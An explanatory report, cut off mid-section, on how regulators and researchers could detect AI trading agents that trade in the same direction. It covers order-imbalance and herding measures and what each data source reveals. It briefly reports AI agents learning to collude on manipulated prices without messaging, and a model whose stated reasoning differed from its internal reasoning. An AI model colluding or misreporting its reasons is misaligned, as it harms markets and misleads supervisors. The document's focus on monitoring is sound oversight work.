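# Detecting AI trading agents that trade in the same direction: order-flow imbalance and the transfer of equity crowding measures

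## Order imbalance, crowding and AI trading agents

Same-direction trading occurs when many investors buy, or many sell, the same asset over the same period. Financial economists have measured it for decades among pension funds, hedge funds and individual investors, largely because investors trading in the same direction can move a price and then be hurt by the move. The same concern now applies to AI trading agents, which are programs built on an AI model, usually a language model, that decide on trades and place orders with little or no human approval of each one. Many agents run on models from a few companies, so agents with unrelated owners could trade in the same direction without communicating. An outsider who wants to detect this sees orders, or perhaps only completed trades, and usually does not know which accounts belong to agents or which model each agent uses.

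### Every purchase is also a sale

If 5,000 shares of a company change hands in an hour, buyers bought 5,000 and sellers sold 5,000, so the market as a whole has no imbalance in that hour or any other. An imbalance appears only when an analyst counts some of the orders and leaves out the other side of those trades.

One way to pick is by trader. For a chosen group, asset and period, the order imbalance is

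(buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

and it runs from −1, when the group only sold, to +1, when it only bought. Suppose ten accounts bought 800 of the 5,000 shares and sold 200. Their imbalance is (800 − 200) / 1,000 = +0.6. Everyone else bought 4,200 and sold 4,800, for an imbalance of about −0.07. The 600 shares that the ten accounts gained are the 600 that the rest of the market gave up; the same quantity looks large in a small group and trivial in a big one.

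The imbalance depends on whether the analyst counts shares or traders. If one of the ten accounts bought all 800 shares and the other nine sold the 200 between them, the imbalance in shares is still +0.6, but the imbalance in traders is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8. Share counts capture the group's pressure on the price, but trader counts are a better measure of agreement among its members, which is what matters when looking for a common cause.

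The other way to pick is by type of order, which doesn't require knowing who traded. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A passive order waits in the book, and an aggressive order executes at once against a waiting one. In ordinary continuous trading, each trade matches an aggressive order with a passive one, so an analyst can count a trade as a buy when the aggressive party bought. If aggressive buyers bought 3,000 of the hour's 5,000 shares and aggressive sellers sold the other 2,000, the aggressive imbalance is +0.2. Researchers can estimate this figure from the public trade record, which lists the price, size and time of each trade but not the traders' names, though they often have to infer which side was aggressive.

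The group's imbalance and the aggressive imbalance can even have opposite signs. If the ten accounts bought their 800 shares with passive orders, each purchase counts as a sale in the aggressive imbalance, because the seller's order triggered the trade. Agents using passive orders could therefore buy heavily while the public record showed net selling. Language models can use either kind of order. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) placed them in a simulated stock market that accepted both market orders, which execute at once, and limit orders, which name a price and wait if nobody meets it.

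Large investors further complicate detection because they rarely trade all at once. A fund that decides to buy 100,000 shares will usually split the purchase into hundreds of small trades over hours or days to avoid pushing up the price. Together, the trades that carry out one investment decision are called a metaorder. Three hundred purchases in a row may therefore come from three hundred agents that agree or from one fund executing a metaorder, and the two look much the same in an anonymous record.

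### Crowding

Crowding means that many investors hold or trade the same positions, so that their trades move the price against one another. It lowers returns, because investors who act on the same signal bid the price up until little of the expected gain remains. It also raises trading costs, because each investor buys at a price that the others have just raised and sells at one that they have just lowered. The worst harm comes from forced selling. When a fund that has invested borrowed money takes a loss, its lender demands cash and the fund has to sell. The sale lowers the price of what other funds hold, which forces some of them to sell too. The losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 are the standard example.

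Only the first two harms appear while the crowd is still forming. Investors who bought the same shares last year and have not traded them since have an order imbalance of zero, yet they could all sell on the same afternoon. A measure built on order flow detects a crowd when its members trade, so it can miss investors who are simply holding the same shares.

### What an AI trading agent is, and why agents might agree

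The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* paper on AI describes agentic AI as systems that "can take autonomous action to achieve specified goals". A trading agent works in a loop. Software gives the model its instructions, its current holdings, recent prices and perhaps some news. The model returns a decision in a fixed format, which the software turns into an order. In Lopez-Lira's market, the agents also explained their reasoning in ordinary language. Older trading algorithms follow rules written by a programmer, but Lopez-Lira points out in slides on the same work that trading by language models has no clear rules or objective function. So it may not be possible to tell from an owner's code which way the agent will trade on a given day.

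A person who asks a chatbot for a stock tip and then places the order is not an AI trading agent, even if they follow the tip exactly. This distinction affects how to read the evidence, because most field data so far concern people who use chatbots, while most evidence on agents comes from simulations.

Agents can reach the same trade without contact in several ways, but the one that sets them apart from earlier investors is using the same model. Two owners whose agents run on the same model also get its tendencies, such as how it interprets a profit warning and which companies it names first. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that, in experimental markets, agents varied less in their trading strategies than human participants did. The agents also priced the asset near its fundamental value and showed little tendency to form bubbles, so their similarity was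 fairly benign. Traders who all sell when the price rises above fundamental value will steady it, provided they are right about the value.

Quantpedia's *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?* tests whether an owner can make a model's choices less uniform by giving it a different persona. This mostly failed. As few as 25 personas reproduced 88% of the composition of the full set, and the result overlapped by 92% with the model's choices with no persona. The choices leaned toward very large technology companies, which Quantpedia attributes to their prominence in the financial media. The model listed stocks from memory and did not place orders. An agent with live data and a narrow task might well behave less uniformly.

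Agents can trade in the same direction because they share news or data, even if they don't share a model. Two agents built on unrelated models can read the same earnings report and both buy, as two human analysts might. This is common in markets, so any test needs a baseline for how much same-direction trading to expect without the shared cause being tested. A test for a shared model that ignores the news will produce false positives when companies report their results.

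Similar instructions can also lead agents to trade in the same direction. Lopez-Lira found that language models keep to the strategy they are given. This is reassuring for each owner, but it means that a popular prompt for momentum trading (buying what has recently risen) could lead many agents to buy the same shares. The finding also suggests that if owners choose different strategies, their instructions may make agents' trades more varied, which Quantpedia's personas did not do.

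The last route is through automatic risk rules, which bypass the model's judgment. Many traders attach these rules to their accounts, such as an order to sell any holding that falls 5% below its purchase price. Agents that bought the same asset at similar prices will all sell when such a rule is triggered, even if they disagree about everything else. This agreement can stay hidden through months of calm trading and then appear all at once in a falling market.

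None of the four routes requires an agent to observe other traders, unlike imitation, in which a trader buys because others are buying. The literature uses "herding" for both. In its statistical sense, the word means only that traders go in the same direction more often than independent traders would, whatever the reason.

Colluding traders hold back from competing, or steer a price, because doing so raises their joint profits, and they need not trade in the same direction or communicate to do it. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs never exchanged messages but gradually arrived at manipulated prices by responding repeatedly to one another's moves. An absence of messages therefore doesn't rule out collusion. A better test, at least in a laboratory, is to hide the other traders' actions from each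 agent. Imitation and learned collusion should then fade, while agreement that comes from a shared model should persist. Nobody can run this test cleanly in a real market, because agents can infer something about what others have done from the price itself.

### How much agreement is a lot

Pairwise correlation, written r, is the correlation between two group members' trades, averaged over all pairs in the group. In the simplest case, each trader buys or sells one share with equal probability. Two such traders choose the same side with probability (1 + r) / 2, so they agree half the time at r = 0 and three-quarters of the time at r = 0.5.

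Agreement of that size does not sound dramatic, but it nearly abolishes the diversity of the group. Let N traders each have demand with variance σ². The variance of their average demand is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

whereas for n independent traders it would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent traders:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 100 traders and r = 0.5, this is 100 / 50.5, or about two, so their average demand swings as widely as that of two independent traders.

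The result also applies to order imbalance, because when everyone trades one share, the group's imbalance equals its average demand. For 100 independent traders, the imbalance has a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to 55 buyers and 45 sellers. At r = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, which corresponds to roughly 85 buyers and 15 sellers.

| Pairwise correlation r | How often two traders agree | Effective number, 100 traders | Effective number, 10,000 traders |
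|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As the group grows, the effective number of independent accounts levels off near 1/r, so new agents add volume but hardly any diversity. Even small correlations matter in a large group. At r = 0.01, two accounts agree 50.5% of the time, which is too close to chance to notice by comparing that pair over a few hundred trades, but 10,000 such accounts move like 99 independent ones. This favours measures that pool the whole group over measures that compare accounts two at a time.

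The formula holds for traders of equal size. If one account among 100 does half of the trading, the effective number is about four even with no correlation. A common model, a common news feed and a common stop-loss rule can all produce the same value of r, so r does not identify the cause.

### The warnings and the state of deployment

Bank of England officials have argued for monitoring agents collectively. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, told Parliament in April 2026 that it would test for "herding" that could amplify selloffs in stressed markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra that June, Breeden (2026) warned that agents responding alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility. She argued that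 the question had widened from whether firms use models well to whether the financial system can "observe and contain their resulting behaviours". She also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading.

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed how firms' use of AI models might threaten financial stability. The Bank's *Speeches* for November 2026 include his second address on the subject, "Principals and Agents", given to a workshop on quantitative finance. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned the workshop that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the standing offers that let others trade promptly. The threat to liquidity is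 a problem for anyone who relies on order imbalance, because agents that supply liquidity can act in unison by cancelling their passive orders, without making any trades to count.

The committee's November assessment found that pressure on liquidity could build even when every system works as its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This is another reason why checks on individual agents will not be enough. For now, officials are studying the problem in simulation. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank, places language-model agents as portfolio managers in an artificial market. Its stated aims include comparing the agents with simple rule-based traders and finding out what drives correlated behaviour.

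Human traders expect a longer wait for AI trading agents. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in that answer, but they agree with Breeden that trading firms now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden differs from them on timing, saying that this "could change quickly".

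The best current figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that overall AI adoption was 86%, but that its use in autonomous trading and execution remained limited. According to Business Quarter, about 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% let them act within defined restrictions, 22% allowed conditional autonomy and 2% allowed broad autonomy. 凤凰网 reports that only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, so the 2% represents about two firms.

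Those percentages cover every use of agents in finance. 凤凰网, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that fewer than a tenth of the firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. The same survey found that firms relied heavily on outside suppliers. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The 79% figure does not measure how many firms' agents would behave alike because they use the same model, since two firms can rent computers from the same cloud company and run entirely different models on them.

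These figures count firms and don't show the share of orders that agents place. They also leave out private individuals who connect an agent to a brokerage account, because the respondents were regulated British institutions. There is little direct evidence of how much money is at stake. Lopez-Lira's slides mention deployed language-model strategies with 50 million under management, in an unstated currency, which is very little for equity markets.

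## Choosing data: what each observer can see

To find out whether agents on the same model trade in the same direction, an analyst needs to know whether each order was to buy or to sell and which model decided on it. An agent's owner knows both, but only for their own agents. A market regulator can see orders from a vast number of accounts without knowing which model, if any, produced them. A model provider, the company whose AI model an agent runs on, knows the model but may never see an order.

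In the table, "algorithm" means the trading program behind an order, and "model" means the AI model that the program uses.

| Data held by | Direction | Account | Owner | Algorithm | Model | Speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, from the public trade record | Inferred, for the aggressive side | No | No | No | No | Almost at once | Trades in the whole market |
| Broker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Only if the customer discloses it | At once | Its own customers |
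| Exchange | Yes | Broker; client code in the EU | Not by name | Firm's code in the EU | No | At once | Its own order book |
| US regulators, from the audit trail | Yes | By code | By code | A flag on some orders | No | Days | US stocks and listed options |
| EU regulators, from transaction reports | Yes | Client, not account | Yes | Firm's own code | No | Next working day | Trades by EU investment firms |
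| Anyone, from Form 13F | Net change over a quarter | No | Manager's name | No | No | Up to 45 days after the quarter | Long positions of large managers |
| Model provider | Often, as a proposal | Its own customer's | Sometimes | Partly, from the prompt | Yes | Before the order | Its customers, in any market |
| Anyone, from a public blockchain | Yes | Address | No | No | Only if someone discloses it | Seconds to minutes | That blockchain |

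### Trades, customers and order books

The public trade record is the most widely available source and the least detailed. In the United States, securities information processors collect quotes and completed trades from the markets and publish them in consolidated feeds, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). An analyst can use such a feed to estimate whether aggressive buyers or sellers dominated a stock between 10:00 and 10:05, but cannot pick out any group of traders. The feed is more useful to someone who already has the trades of a few hundred known agents and can compare them with the market's total volume to judge whether the group is big enough to matter.

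A broker knows its customers by name and receives their orders before the market does. It may also know that an order came through a programming interface and not a phone app, which suggests that software placed the order but doesn't show what kind. However, a broker can report accounts that trade alike only when they are all its own customers. If ten agents running on the same model trade through ten different brokers, each broker sees only one of the accounts and can't compare it with the other nine.

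An exchange receives passive orders that never trade, and their cancellations, so it can watch for liquidity suppliers withdrawing together. But each exchange has only its own order book, and the SEC's release lists 26 national securities exchanges for stocks and options. Brokers spread orders among them, so same-direction trading that is obvious across the whole market could look like a few scattered orders on any one exchange.

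### What the US audit trail records

US regulators do have a record that joins these pieces. The SEC rule *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory association to build a single system for tracking customers' orders, which they reported complete in July 2024. The system records each order from the moment a broker receives it through routing, changes, cancellation and execution. It covers listed stocks, listed options and shares traded over the counter, and took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC calls it the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets.

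The exchanges run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) under the CAT NMS Plan. Under the plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), brokers report each new order's side, quantity, order type, any limit price, duration, account code, account holder type and any special handling instructions. Timestamps on electronic events are accurate to at least a millisecond. These data are enough to calculate an order imbalance for any set of accounts, counting shares or traders, including orders that never executed.

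Parent-order identifiers and stop prices give a regulator information that the public record lacks. When a broker splits an order into child orders, each child carries its parent's identifier, so a regulator can tell one fund's metaorder from hundreds of separate decisions. If an agent splits the order itself, the broker receives what look like independent orders, but the account code still links them. The handling instructions also include stop prices, so a regulator could count the stop-loss orders waiting just below the market before a fall triggers them. It would miss any stop-loss rule in an agent's own software, which sends no order until the price has dropped.

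The trail identifies people by code. Each broker gives each trading account a permanent code, which must not be the real account number. A second code, the customer identifier, stays the same across brokers. The broker scrambles the customer's tax number, and a separate system inside the trail scrambles the result again to produce the identifier, so the trail never stores the tax number. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in January, also removed the requirement to report names, addresses and years of birth. A regulator must now ask the broker who is behind a code.

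This loss of names hardly affects the search for same-direction trading, because an analyst only needs to know that two accounts have different owners. A bigger obstacle is that the customer identifier belongs to the account holder, or to a person authorized to give trading instructions, rather than to the software. If the owner switches an agent to another model, the identifier doesn't change, and two agents that trade through one account look like a single trader.

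The closest thing to an algorithm label in the audit trail is the handling instruction ALG, but filtering by it would collect many human decisions and leave out AI agents. The CAT NMS Plan's *How should Industry Members populate handling instructions for orders received or originated* explains that a broker reports ALG when an order arrives with an instruction to use a trading algorithm. A human fund manager who asks for execution at the day's volume-weighted average price therefore gets the flag. An AI agent that decides to buy and sends an ordinary market order doesn't. The flag is also not applied to the smaller orders that an algorithm sends out, or to a customer's order when the broker's trader chooses to use an algorithm.

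No field for an order's terms, account or handling identifies an AI model. Brokers have until 8 a.m. on the third day after a trade to correct faulty account codes, so the trail is better suited to reconstructing a selloff than to stopping one.

### Algorithm codes in Europe

European rules come closer to what an analyst would want. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, investment firms report their transactions to national regulators. According to the recitals to the reporting rules, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, a report should use "unique, robust and consistent identifiers" for any computer algorithm that makes the investment decision or chooses where or how to execute the order.

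Separate codes for the investment decision and its execution are useful for tracking AI agents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which governs firms that use algorithmic trading, distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms. An agent might decide to buy 10,000 shares and pass the order to a conventional program that splits it up. With separate codes, a regulator can group orders by the program that chose the direction and ignore a shared execution program. The US flag would not allow this. An annex to the regulation sets the content and format of trading firms' own order records. A companion regulation, 2017/580, requires exchanges to keep codes for the client, the decision-maker and the executing algorithm alongside orders, including orders that never trade.

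The codes still don't identify the model. Each firm assigns its own codes to tell its algorithms apart, so two firms whose agents run on the same model will report them under unrelated codes. A regulator could learn that algorithm 17 at one firm and algorithm B4 at another nearly always buy together, but would have to ask both firms why. The codes also cover only algorithms inside the investment firm, so if a private customer runs an agent at home and connects it to a broker, the report will probably show only the customer.

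### Quarterly holdings reports

Researchers outside government cannot freely use either set of records, so much work on crowding relies on Form 13F, a public US filing in which institutions that manage at least $100 million must disclose their holdings. Miori and Cucuringu (2022), in *SEC Form 13F-HR*, used filings from 8,166 institutions between 2013 and 2021. They compared each institution's holdings of a stock at the ends of consecutive quarters, treated increases as purchases and decreases as sales, and calculated the order imbalance from the previous section, once by shares and once by number of institutions. They required at least 50 active institutions per stock, because a stock that only one fund has traded always has an imbalance of +1 or −1.

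Miori and Cucuringu infer that institutions tend to build up common positions at different times but reduce them at closer to the same time. The institutions they studied were mostly conventional investors, and the study period ended before language-model agents came into use.

The form is poorly suited to detecting agents that trade together. If a manager buys 10,000 shares in July and sells them in August, its holdings at the end of September show no change. Two managers that bought ten weeks apart in the same quarter appear to have traded together. The form also omits short positions, arrives up to 45 days after the quarter ends, and combines a manager's portfolios, so one agent's trades can't be separated from the rest of the firm's. It might reveal many large managers slowly moving into the same stocks. Ancerno, a commercial database of institutions' individual trades, avoids the quarterly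 gaps, but it doesn't show which model made a trade either.

### Requests without orders, orders without models

Providers of hosted models can see the prompts and answers behind an agent's trades, which no market record contains. A prompt may include the agent's instructions, holdings and news, and the answer may be a decision such as "buy 200 shares". A large provider could see thousands of these answers before any of the orders reach a market, even when the agents' owners use different brokers in different countries.

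The model provider doesn't know which of its models' trading decisions became orders. An owner testing a strategy on ten years of past prices will generate thousands of decisions that never reach a broker, and to the provider they can look exactly like live ones. Live decisions may also be blocked or changed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of research on trading agents built on language models, describes one design in which the model may only propose a trade, and separate software checks the proposal against the owner's limits and approvals before any order goes out. The owner's software may also cut 200 shares to 50, or combine the answers of several models. The provider may not know how many owners there are, because its customer is sometimes a software company that serves many investors. When an owner runs an open-weight model,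 one whose files are public, on their own computer, no provider receives the request.

According to Ren and colleagues, an audit trail still shows a supervisor what an agent ordered but no longer shows why. The supervisor cannot solve this by asking each owner once which model they use, because vendors change hosted models without notice.

In principle, an AI provider and a market regulator could match their records. The provider would list the times, stocks and directions of one customer's decisions, and the regulator would look for an account whose orders followed each decision by a few seconds. If an unrelated account had a one-in-100 chance of matching any given decision, and the matches were independent, it would match five in a row only once in ten billion attempts. Matches are not independent when thousands of accounts buy the same stock after a news report, so the method would work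 best on quiet days. The provider would also have to hand over customers' requests, and a market regulator's powers over brokers and exchanges may not extend to an AI company.

The logs may not exist when someone requests them. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but Ren and colleagues note that the Act doesn't list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. US record-keeping rules cover a broker's books, but it is unclear whether an agent's prompts and memory count as records under those rules.

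### Labelling agents

A simpler remedy would be to put the model's name on the order, or in a register that a regulator could link to the order. Industry groups have begun to improve the labelling of algorithms in general. Klein (2026), in *EMEA Trading Conference 2026*, a technical update from the FIX Trading Community, lists algorithm identification in order executions among the additions to FIX, the message format that financial firms use to send orders. Mondo Visione's *FIX Releases New Guidelines On Algo Testing And Certification* (2026) reports that in June the same body published recommended practices for testing and certifying algorithms, including a standard electronic way to send the results to trading partners and regulators. The TRADE's *Strengthening testing and approval workflows amid algo trading recommendations from industry body* reports that the certificates are meant to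 define each algorithm precisely, "beyond identifiers", and to improve firms' internal inventories. Those inventories could easily include the name of the model behind each algorithm. A European regulator could then look up algorithm 17 and algorithm B4 and find that they use the same model.

Ren and colleagues propose a standard decision record for AI trading agents that ties each order to its inputs, the model version and settings, the authorization and the broker's confirmation. They also propose packaging this evidence so that supervisors could compare it across firms. The record is mainly meant to let an auditor reconstruct a single decision, but a supervisor could also use it to group orders by model and calculate the order-flow imbalance for each group.

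US rules already require anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million of listed securities in a day, or ten times those amounts in a month, to register as a large trader. The SEC issues each large trader a number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. A register of AI agents could work the same way but would need a different threshold, because thousands of small accounts using one model could each stay far below the current one and still trade in the same direction.

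Labels seem to help monitors. In a simulation that Ren and colleagues review, language models monitoring for misconduct relied on names that revealed each agent's role. Removing the names lowered the monitors' F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points. The simulation tested detection of misconduct rather than same-direction trading, but the difficulty of working without labels is similar.

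The objections are mostly that a label might not be informative. Owners would supply it themselves, and a regulator would struggle to check it. A label that gives only the model family could group versions that behave differently, while one that gives the exact version would go out of date whenever the vendor updated the model. Some agents are teams in which one model reads the news and another places the trade, so a single model name would mislead. The model may also matter less than what the owner builds around it. In one live trading contest in the survey, an agent's design affected profit more than the choice of model did. That result may not hold for trade direction, though, because two agents can buy the same stock and earn different returns if one sells too late.

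Cost and privacy are also arguments against labels. The SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is lower, at about $156 million, but after that history a new mandatory field would face resistance. Public labels would also let other traders anticipate a group of agents' trades and trade against them. Confidential reporting would avoid this, and a dated entry for each change of model would cover most of the updates that an owner knows about. False declarations would remain a problem, but a supervisor could look for accounts whose trading didn't fit their label. On balance, a confidential model field looks worth having, at least for regulated firms, which already keep inventories of their algorithms.

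### Alpha Arena and the missing measurement

Public blockchains already provide a little labelled data. When a trading venue records its trades on a blockchain, anyone can see what each address bought and sold. An address is like an account number without a name. One person can hold many, and the record doesn't show whether a human, a simple program or a language model controls an address, so somebody has to publish that information before its trades can be labelled.

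In the Alpha Arena contest, six leading AI models used real money to trade crypto perpetuals, which are derivatives that follow a coin's price and never expire. Most of the models lost money over the short season. According to Ren and colleagues, each time the system called a model, it returned a trade, its size and leverage (the use of borrowed money to enlarge a position), a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. Because the trades are on a blockchain, an outsider can check what the models did without relying on the models' own reports.

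That is useful because the models' accounts of their trades are unreliable. If two models bought the same coin on the same day, their justifications may not explain why. In one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning, and stated confidence didn't track performance. By the survey's provisional coding, the arena's records also lack each model's exact version and settings, so even this labelled data identifies the models only loosely.

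Six accounts are too few to settle whether agents herd, although Ren and colleagues suggest that data from live arenas could do so. Six accounts form only 15 pairs, and if each model has one account, no pair shares a model. In that case, the data can't show whether agents on the same model agree more than agents on different ones. Testing that would require several accounts per model, preferably with different owners and instructions.

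It could still reveal strong agreement between different models. If the accounts were independent, the average correlation across the 15 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.06 with 20 daily observations, so an average above roughly 0.12 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Weaker correlations would be indistinguishable from noise, although they can still matter in a large group. Even a high average would be hard to interpret, because all six models faced the same few weeks of crypto prices.

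Nobody seems to have applied a market-level herding measure to live agent trading. Ren and colleagues found no example in the studies they reviewed. They looked for correlation between agents' positions and for the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, a standard test of whether a group's trades in a stock lean to one side more than chance would explain. They could read some studies only as abstracts or summaries, so they may have missed one. The arena's trades are public, and calculating either measure requires little more than a list of who bought and who sold.

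## Measuring same-direction trading in a known group

Same-direction trading is easiest to measure when an analyst knows which accounts belong to the group, perhaps because a model provider or a register has listed them. The analyst still has to test whether the accounts trade together more than chance would produce, since 20 unrelated accounts that trade the same stock will rarely split exactly ten to ten. Economists have studied this problem for decades using evidence from pension funds, mutual funds, banks and high-frequency trading firms. None of that evidence concerns agents built on language models, so the methods are more useful here than the findings.

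### The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, introduced the measure that became standard. For one stock in one period, it starts with the number of accounts that were net buyers, B, and the number that were net sellers, S. Accounts that didn't change their holding drop out. The measure is

H = |B / (B + S) − p| − A

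The fraction B / (B + S) is the stock's buying share, and p is the group's average buying share across all the stocks it traded in that period. Subtracting p adjusts for periods when the whole group has new money to invest. The measure uses the absolute value because a stock that everyone sells shows as much agreement as one that everyone buys.

The last term, A, is the gap that luck would produce. Even if every account decides independently and buys with probability p, a stock's buying share will usually miss p by some distance, and A is the average size of that miss. Kremer (2011), in *Herding of Institutional Traders*, writes it out using the binomial distribution:

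A = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × |k/n − p|

Here n is the number of active accounts, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k buyers from n accounts, and the sum runs over every k from 0 to n.

Suppose 20 accounts traded a stock, 15 of them bought it, and p is 0.5. The buying share is 0.75, so the raw gap is 0.25. For 20 independent accounts, A is about 0.088, which leaves H at about 0.162.

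One such reading is weak evidence, because twenty independent accounts would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time. In a market of 1,000 stocks, about 40 would look this lopsided by chance. A stock with ten buyers and ten sellers gets a score of −0.088. If the accounts are independent, the positive and negative scores cancel out over many stocks, so researchers report the average.

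### Low scores among funds, and a reason to doubt them

Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to 769 US pension funds between 1985 and 1989, using quarterly changes in their holdings. The average score was 0.027 and the median was 0.001. They explain that if p is 0.5, this average means 52.7% of managers traded a typical stock in one direction and 47.3% in the other. The low scores surprised them, because these managers competed for the same clients and the same firm evaluated them all. The score was 0.061 for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.016 for the largest fifth, but the managers did very little of their trading in the smallest companies.

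Mutual funds scored only slightly higher. In *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, Wermers studied nearly all US mutual funds from 1975 to 1994 and found an average score of 0.034 over 109,486 combinations of stock and quarter. Aggressive growth funds averaged about 0.040, and growth-and-income funds about 0.016.

These figures probably understate the agreement. Frey, Herbst and Walter (2014), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding*, show that the measure correctly gives zero when accounts trade independently but subtracts too much for chance when they do not. If each of 20 accounts buys a stock with probability 0.75, the raw gap averages about 0.25, nearly all of it due to the real tilt toward buying. The formula still subtracts 0.088, the gap that chance would produce if there were no tilt.

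The error shrinks as more accounts trade. The table assumes that p is 0.5 and that accounts buy half of the stocks with probability 0.75 and the other half with probability 0.25, so the true tilt is always 0.25.

| Active accounts per stock | Chance term A | Average score for a true tilt of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.162 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.237 |

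The score understates weak tilts by a larger proportion than strong ones. With 20 active accounts, an average score of 0.027 corresponds to a true tilt of about 0.09, which puts 59% of accounts on one side rather than 52.7%. This difference matters in a large group. When tilts toward buying and selling are equally common, the pairwise correlation is four times the square of the tilt, so the effective number of independent traders could reach about 340 with a tilt of 0.027 but only about 31 with a tilt of 0.09.

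The error also distorts comparisons between groups. Wermers was surprised that funds with the same stated objective often herded no more than all funds together. Frey and colleagues point out that a subgroup has fewer active traders per stock, which by itself lowers its score. An analyst who compares the agents on one model with all agents would face the same bias, and could mistake the more uniform group for the less uniform one.

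Frey and colleagues propose an unbiased measure that uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. For example, if p is 0.5, n accounts trade every stock and the true tilt is d, the squared gap averages d² + (0.25 − d²)/n, and an analyst who knows n can solve for d. A cruder fix is to draw the same number of accounts at random from each group before comparing the groups.

Even agents with the same model, instructions and data might not reach the highest possible score. Ren and colleagues note that agents' decisions don't reliably repeat on identical inputs, so two copies of one agent can take opposite sides of a trade. Running the same agent many times on the same inputs would show how much agreement is achievable.

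### Following others or repeating oneself

The standard measure treats each period separately, so it can't show whether some accounts trade first and others later. Sias (2004), in *Institutional Herding*, found that institutions' demand for a stock in one quarter was positively correlated with their demand for it in the previous quarter. He divided this correlation into the part that comes from institutions following each other and the part that comes from institutions repeating their own earlier trades.

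To divide the correlation, the analyst pairs every account active in a stock this period with every account active in it last period. A pair adds to the correlation if both accounts leaned the same way relative to their period's average, and reduces it if they leaned opposite ways. Pairs that match an account with itself measure repetition, and all other pairs measure following. If the same 20 accounts are active in both periods, 20 of the 400 pairs match an account with itself and 380 match different accounts.

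One AI trading agent's metaorder could look like many agents trading in the same direction. The pairing distinguishes the two cases if the analyst has account codes and not just the public trade record.

The share of the correlation that comes from following others depends heavily on the length of the period. Kremer and Nautz (2011), in *Short-Term Herding of Institutional Traders*, used German regulatory records of 1,120 financial institutions trading for their own accounts between July 2006 and March 2009. From one day to the next, the correlation was 0.18, and institutions repeating their own trades accounted for 56% of it. From quarter to quarter, it was 0.20, and following others accounted for 92%. One likely reason is that an institution may take days to complete a purchase but seldom takes months. The number of pairs also affects this share, because as more institutions trade a stock,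 pairs of different institutions multiply much faster than pairs that match an institution with itself. Sias devised an adjusted version of the measure for comparing stocks with different numbers of traders.

"Following" here means only that one account traded later than another and in the same direction. Sias thought his results fitted best with institutions inferring information from each other's trades. Choi and Sias (2009) later studied whole industries in *Institutional industry herding*. They found an average correlation of 0.40 between one quarter's buying share and the next, and attributed it mainly to correlated signals. Correlated signals are also the more natural explanation for agents that share a model. If one owner's agent runs at 10:00 and another's at 10:30, and both react to the same report by buying, the second will seem to have followed the first.

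### High-frequency traders in London

The closest precedent for measuring agreement among automated traders is *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders* (Benos, Brugler and colleagues, 2016), a working paper that was published in a journal the following year. It compared ten high-frequency trading firms with the ten largest investment banks in the data, using regulatory records of each firm's trades in 92 large British stocks on the London Stock Exchange from September to December 2012, about 25 million trades in all.

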